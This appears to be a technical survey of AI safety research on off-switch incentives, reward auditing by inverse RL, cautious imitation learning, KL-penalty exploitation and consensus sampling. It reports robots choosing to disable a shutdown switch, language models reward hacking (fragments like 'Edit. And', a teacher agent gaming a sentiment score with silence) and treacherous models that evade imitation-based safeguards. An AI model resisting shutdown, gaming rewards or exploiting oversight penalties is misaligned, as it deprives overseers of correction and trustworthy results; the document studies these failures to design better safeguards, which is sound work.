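| 0% | 10 | Never better to wait |

The incentive therefore shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, which it will if it learns successfully. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a useful robot as one that keeps a fine balance between its own uncertainty and the person's rationality.

A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also point out that a robot that knows exactly what a person wants may still choose something disastrous because it lacks a fact the person has. In the simple game, the robot isn't missing any such facts.

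### What if the prior or the model of the person is wrong?

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that a programming error in the set of possible rewards can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the programmer in the lawn example forgets the reward under which the lawn matters. The robot is then certain that crossing is worth 10. If it expects the person to make mistakes 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.5, so it would rather disable the switch. If the person pressed the switch, the robot would stay certain and conclude that the press was a mistake, because a reward with a prior of zero still has a posterior of zero.

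The same error defeats cautious planning, since plan A's worst outcome now appears to be 10. Cautious planning can fail even if the robot only underestimates the probability of the forgotten reward. If the robot gives it 1% instead of 10%, the worst tenth of plan A's outcomes averages 4, which beats plan B. Risk aversion and the off switch are therefore poor backups for each other if both depend on the same posterior.

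A wrong model of the person causes a similar problem. If the robot in the first row of the table thinks its owner is wrong 40% of the time, it will act immediately, even if the owner is never wrong.

Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot that infers people's preferences, and so sometimes disobeys, can serve them better than one that follows every order literally when those orders are imperfect. They accepted that it does worse if its model leaves out something people care about or if it misjudges how rational they are. They suggested that robots should look for signs that their model is wrong and err on the side of obedience.

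Designers could also stop the robot from ever becoming too certain. If the probability it assigned to harm never fell below 10%, it would keep waiting for anyone who erred less than 36% of the time. But it would keep asking even about harmless plans, and it would still stop asking if each interruption lost more than the 5 it expected to gain. Designers would also have to include the right kind of harm among the possibilities the robot considers.

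Carey argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as requiring only that one small, verified module be correct, not the entire prior and reward function. This addresses the shared point of failure more directly. But he also found problems with simple ways of building this kind of shutdown into a system that learns values, so it is more a goal for designers than a finished solution.

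### Inferring a language model's reward in order to audit it

Researchers have also used trained language models as the demonstrators in IRL, to infer the reward that would explain their behaviour. This could help reveal reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia models to avoid toxic language. They then looked for a reward that scored each trained model's answers above those of the original model. According to one of the paper's figures, the inferred reward classified text as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter one, but the paper's summary gives a maximum of 85%. Training new models on the inferred rewards reduced toxicity about as well as, or better than, training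 on the original reward.

A single inferred reward can look more certain than it is. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, therefore kept a posterior and divided the audit into three stages:

1. Infer a distribution over rewards from pairs of answers, one from the trained model and one from the original.
2. Add more pairs in successive rounds, and check where the inferred reward is still uncertain.
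3. Train the original model on the inferred reward and compare it with a model trained on the true one.

For toxicity, the inferred reward gave the higher score to the trained model's answer in 75% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% with an 8-billion-parameter one. For helpfulness, it did so in about 73% of pairs with both models.

The third stage gave the strongest evidence. When trained on the reward from the first round, the model hacked it by writing fragments such as "Edit. And" to avoid toxic words, so an auditor who had stopped after one round would have had a reward that was unsafe to optimise. When trained on rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluently and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

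The second stage is less convincing. Bou and colleagues treat a narrowing posterior as evidence that the audit is resolving the ambiguity. But in their model, if the fitting works properly, the variance $\sigma_j^2$ of each reward weight changes after a round as follows:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{old}}^2} + \sum_i \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\,(\Delta\phi_{ij})^2$$

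where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the trained model's answer is the better one in pair $i$, $\Delta\phi_{ij}$ is the difference between the two answers on feature $j$, and $\alpha$ is now a fixed scale. The added term can't be negative, so the posterior narrows whether or not any of the candidate rewards is right. The learner that mistook a driver's inattention for a preference also became more confident with more data.

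Uncertainty was also a good way to detect irrelevant keywords planted in prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86–0.88, compared with 0.55–0.58 for a toxicity classifier that looked only at the output. But it may mostly measure how unusual the text is, because the reward is a weighted sum of features and its variance grows as those features move away from their average.

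Other work tries to make the audit more precise. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on the pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, and report that the resulting reward works better for retraining than one from standard IRL. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to find out which features of an answer earn the reward. They start from the relation

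$$R(x,\tau) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_E(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau\mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training on human feedback, $\pi_E$ is the model after it, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. If training made an answer 20 times as likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, that answer's reward is 0.3 higher than the reward of an answer whose probability didn't change.

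Beigi and colleagues train a network to estimate this reward and use a sparse autoencoder to divide it into features. They flag the features that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of reward hacking, then retrain the model without those features or with a penalty on them. They report that the estimated reward has a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward, that the method detects hacked answers with over 90% precision, and that the model's other abilities fall by no more than 3%. The method needs examples of each kind of hacking, so it is better suited to finding more cases of a known kind than to discovering a new one.

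In all these tests, the researchers could check the inferred reward because they knew what reward had shaped the model. An auditor of an unfamiliar model usually wouldn't know this. The relation above also holds for any two models that give every answer some probability, whether or not the trained one pursues a goal, so the inferred reward summarises how training changed the model's answers. It can miss behaviour that the audit's prompts don't bring out. For example, an auditor of the GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code for teaching would probably have inferred a harmless reward if none of the prompts had mentioned class materials.

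## Can an imitator be guaranteed to avoid what its demonstrator would avoid?

In theory it can, if the imitator can ask the demonstrator for help and one of the models it considers describes the demonstrator exactly. But the proven limits are very loose, and researchers don't yet know how to run the method at the scale of a language model.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed this imitator for situations that never restart. Earlier guarantees, including the one for DAgger, assume that the learner can return to the same starting point after a mistake. A driver who has wrecked their only car can't do that, and neither can a sales representative who has offended a client.

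### Using the lowest plausible probability

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator. Each model is a policy, which here can depend on the whole history, and has a prior weight. At every step, the imitator works like this:

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
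3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Ask the demonstrator to act with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the third model would need a weight of 0.1 × 0.98, or 0.098, so only the first two stay. With $\alpha = 0.01$, all four stay. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore makes the imitator more cautious.

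If two models remain and disagree about three actions, the calculation goes as follows.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Imitator takes it without asking | Total probability if model 1 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

The minima add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks with probability 0.2. The last column includes the actions the demonstrator chooses when asked. None of its totals is more than 1.2 times the demonstrator's own probability for that action. In general, if the true model is among those kept and the imitator asks with probability $\theta$, no action becomes more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it was for the demonstrator, so an action the demonstrator would never take still has probability zero.

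This also limits what a hidden planner, the kind feared in the debate on inner optimisers, could do if it were one of the kept models. It could make an action less likely, which would lead to more questions, but it couldn't raise an action's probability above the true model's.

### What the theorems say

Cohen and colleagues proved that if the true model has prior weight $w$, then with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$ it always stays among the models kept. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a billion, this probability is at least 99.9%.

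They also proved that the imitator asks less and less often. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The questions may never stop. For example, a $1/\sqrt{t}$ probability of a question at step $t$ is compatible with the theorem and would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

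Their main theorem concerns unlikely events. Let $q$ be the probability that an event happens within $t$ steps when the demonstrator acts throughout. Let $p$ be the probability that it happens when the imitator acts and the true model stays among those kept. The small factors of $1+\theta$ multiply from step to step, and the proof shows that

$$p \le q\,e^{(t^2 s/p)^{1/3}}$$

However bad the event is, $p$ must approach zero as $q$ does, but the bound shrinks extremely slowly. With three actions and the weights above, $s$ is about $7 \times 10^{34}$. Over 1,000 steps, the theorem then doesn't constrain $p$ unless $q$ is below $e^{-4\times10^{13}}$, so it doesn't limit the risk of an accident that the demonstrator would cause once in a billion runs. The theorem does rule out events that the demonstrator would never cause, apart from the 0.1% chance that the true model drops out.

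The imitator did far better than this in a simulation. A travel agent recommended restaurants to three clients, who each had their own odds of wanting vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, local specialities or somewhere photogenic. The imitator had 531,441 models of the agent, including the true one. A client would quit if some other set of tastes explained the recommendations at least 100 times as well as their own did. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit, and the imitator asked the agent for help 487 times per run on average. That was about 4% of the steps that called for a recommendation, which made up three-eighths of the total. If the prior weights were equal, the theorem's limit $s$ would have been about $2 \times 10^{50}$.

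### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on the true demonstrator being on the list of models. Suppose the demonstrator never takes action B, but both models on the list give it a probability of 0.2. The imitator then takes B one time in five without asking, because it asks only when the models disagree. Cohen and colleagues accept that this assumption is infeasible in many settings, since a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. They hope for a weaker result that only requires the best available model to avoid the bad event.

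A broad enough list would make the assumption more plausible. The list could contain every program that runs in linear time, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. The imitator would then be computable, but it would need an enormous amount of computation. With $\alpha$ at one in a billion, it might have to find up to a billion models of a person among all the others and consult them before each action.

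Someone also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$. If $\alpha$ is too large, the true model may be excluded, but each tenfold reduction multiplies the limit on the number of questions by 1,000. The theorem on unlikely events assumes that the world responds the same way whoever chose the action. A client who answers an email differently after learning that a machine wrote it would break this assumption.

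The guarantee does not protect against a harmful demonstrator. Once the models all predict that the driver will roll through the stop sign nine times in ten, the imitator does the same without asking the driver. Asking wouldn't help much, because the driver would also choose to roll through nine times in ten.

### How many questions would it need to ask?

Cohen presented the method to other alignment researchers in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the discussion, Christiano argued that the number of questions could grow in proportion to $1/w$. In a simplified version of his example, each of a million wrong models predicts the demonstrator perfectly except at one moment, which is different for each model. Each question then eliminates only one model, so the imitator needs about a million questions.

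Cohen agreed that the worst case could require at least that many questions and said his own bound was worse, but he thought the example was unrealistic. Most wrong models would make different predictions from the start, so each question might eliminate half of them, and 20 questions would be enough for a million models. Treacherous models, which predict correctly until a good moment to cause harm, are harder to eliminate. He expected the number of questions to depend mainly on how much prior weight these models have compared with the true model.

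Christiano replied that this ratio could be large enough to be fatal. If the intended model takes 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, the ratio is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Cohen guessed that the intended model would be simpler, because a treacherous model has to predict what the demonstrator would do and also determine when to depart from it. Christiano didn't find this decisive, because a short program can generate and run a much longer one, so a treacherous model could derive the model of the person without storing it. Neither had a way to measure the lengths of the two models' descriptions.

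Another participant thought most of the danger came from the ways ordinary neural network training differs from Bayesian updating. The theorems don't cover those differences.

### Why a penalty for leaving the imitator can fail

When developers train a language model further by reinforcement learning, the usual penalty for moving away from the original imitator, or base model, is proportional to the KL divergence,

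$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_0$ the base model. The unit is the nat. The best trade between reward $R$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, is the relation that Beigi and colleagues used to infer a reward, solved for the policy:

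$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

If the base model gives an answer probability zero, the trained model does too. But suppose the base model gives an answer a probability of one in a million, and the reward for that answer is 2 higher than for any other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model is about 485 times as likely to give that answer as all the others combined. The penalty therefore protects against an answer the demonstrator would never give only if the imitating base model gives it probability zero.

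A Bayesian imitator can rarely be guaranteed to avoid what its demonstrator would avoid, which is the central point of Cohen and colleagues' *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001, and the agent matches the imitator exactly. The divergence that training reduces, from the person to the imitator, is then only 0.001 nats. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

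Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this in an unfamiliar situation:

1. Something happens for the first time in the agent's history, and a short program can describe it.
2. For every model that fits the record so far, there is a twin that behaves identically until this event and then pursues reward as well as it can.
3. The twin's program is longer only by what it takes to describe the event, the reward and the search for a plan. The record can't count against the twin, because both models have made the same predictions.
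4. If the extra length is 20 bits, the twins together have about a millionth of the imitator's total weight. The agent can therefore behave as they do at a cost of about 14 nats.

This penalty doesn't grow with the number of steps, because later actions match what the twins predict. A penalty that looks strict when averaged over a long conversation may therefore be loose in total. More demonstrations barely help because, although they make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, simple events with no precedent keep occurring.

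The theorem applies to an idealised imitator that considers every program. It shows that some policy earns nearly the maximum reward and incurs little penalty, though a real agent would still have to find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if earning that much reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to do so is to take control of whatever issues the reward.

### The silent teacher

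Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The teacher could depart from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total over an episode of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

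With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which the program scored as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty exchanges. The first few silences used most of the budget, and later ones used little. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher that had moved less far from the base model.

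| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

When the researchers doubled the episode length but kept the same total divergence budget, the average divergence per token halved. But the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. This supports their advice to watch the total divergence instead of the average.

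A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior that occurs in one of every 22,000 conversations occur in all of them. The researchers doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so they think the agent moved much further from people than from the model of people. Their doubt rests on a guess about the training data, which may include badly formatted transcripts with empty turns.

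The experiment confirms that an agent can easily steer an imitator into simple behavior that people wouldn't show, but not that the best way to earn reward is generally simple, because silence would have been simple whatever the reward. The result wasn't catastrophic, but the agent was restrained by a hard limit, which is stricter than the usual penalty per token. The researchers had tried that penalty and found that it either prevented learning or stopped mattering once the agent discovered a strategy that earned high reward.

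### Penalising departures from the cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty from the 2022 imitator instead. They summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

In the table of three actions, a Bayesian imitator that weights both models equally gives action C a probability of 0.2, so the penalty for an agent that always takes C is $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats. If model 1 is right, the demonstrator takes C only 10% of the time, and the penalty should be 2.30 nats. The cautious imitator produces this penalty because it gives C the lower of the two models' probabilities, 0.1. If model 2 is right, the penalty should be 1.20 nats, so 2.30 is too strict. As long as the true model is among those kept, the cautious imitator's penalty is never weaker than one measured from the real demonstrator.

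The agent may have no acceptable action when the models disagree strongly, so it has to be able to stop and ask for help. The restriction can also block useful methods that no demonstrator would have tried. Cohen and colleagues accept this and aim for "decently-superhuman" performance, not the best possible. They couldn't test the proposal because they had no practical version of the cautious imitator.

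### Practical approximations

The obvious approximation is to train several imitators and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, but a handful of similar networks can easily make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues call the approach a possible step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

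Recent experiments with robots and simulated control tasks show that it is hard to know when disagreement between imitators is large enough to matter. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the threshold for asking for help as hard to set in advance, and instead trains the imitators to keep their disagreement within chosen limits. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) studies a method that penalises a learner wherever a group of clones disagrees more than it normally does on the demonstrations. For one type of learner, the disagreement often stayed below the threshold, so the reward was almost always positive and gave the learner little useful correction.

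Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a method for existing generative models that uses a similar calculation. It picks one of $k$ models at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities that the models give it}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

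where $s$ is now the number of models that someone assumes to be safe. If it accepts nothing after $R$ rounds, it gives no answer. With the two models in the table, $s = 1$ and one round, it produces the three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and abstains with probability 0.2, exactly as often as the cautious imitator asks. A second round reduces abstention to 0.04 but raises the probability of action C to 0.12.

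Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average for the safest $s$ models. The bound doesn't require anyone to define "unsafe" or know which models are safe, or any model to match a demonstrator exactly. In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned one of those pictures, while choosing a source at random would have done so a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With so few prompts, a true failure rate of up to 12% is still plausible, and the source that hid the number was deliberately made easy to catch.

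Hostile models may be a bigger problem outside this test. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the method, and proposes identifying such models after failed rounds and excluding them. The original bound allows for hostile models, so such an attack presumably raises the risk towards that bound but not above it.

A more basic obstacle with language models is that even safe models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer. The overlap between their probabilities can shrink exponentially with the answer's length, and then the method almost always abstains. It is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers, where safe models are more likely to give similar probabilities.
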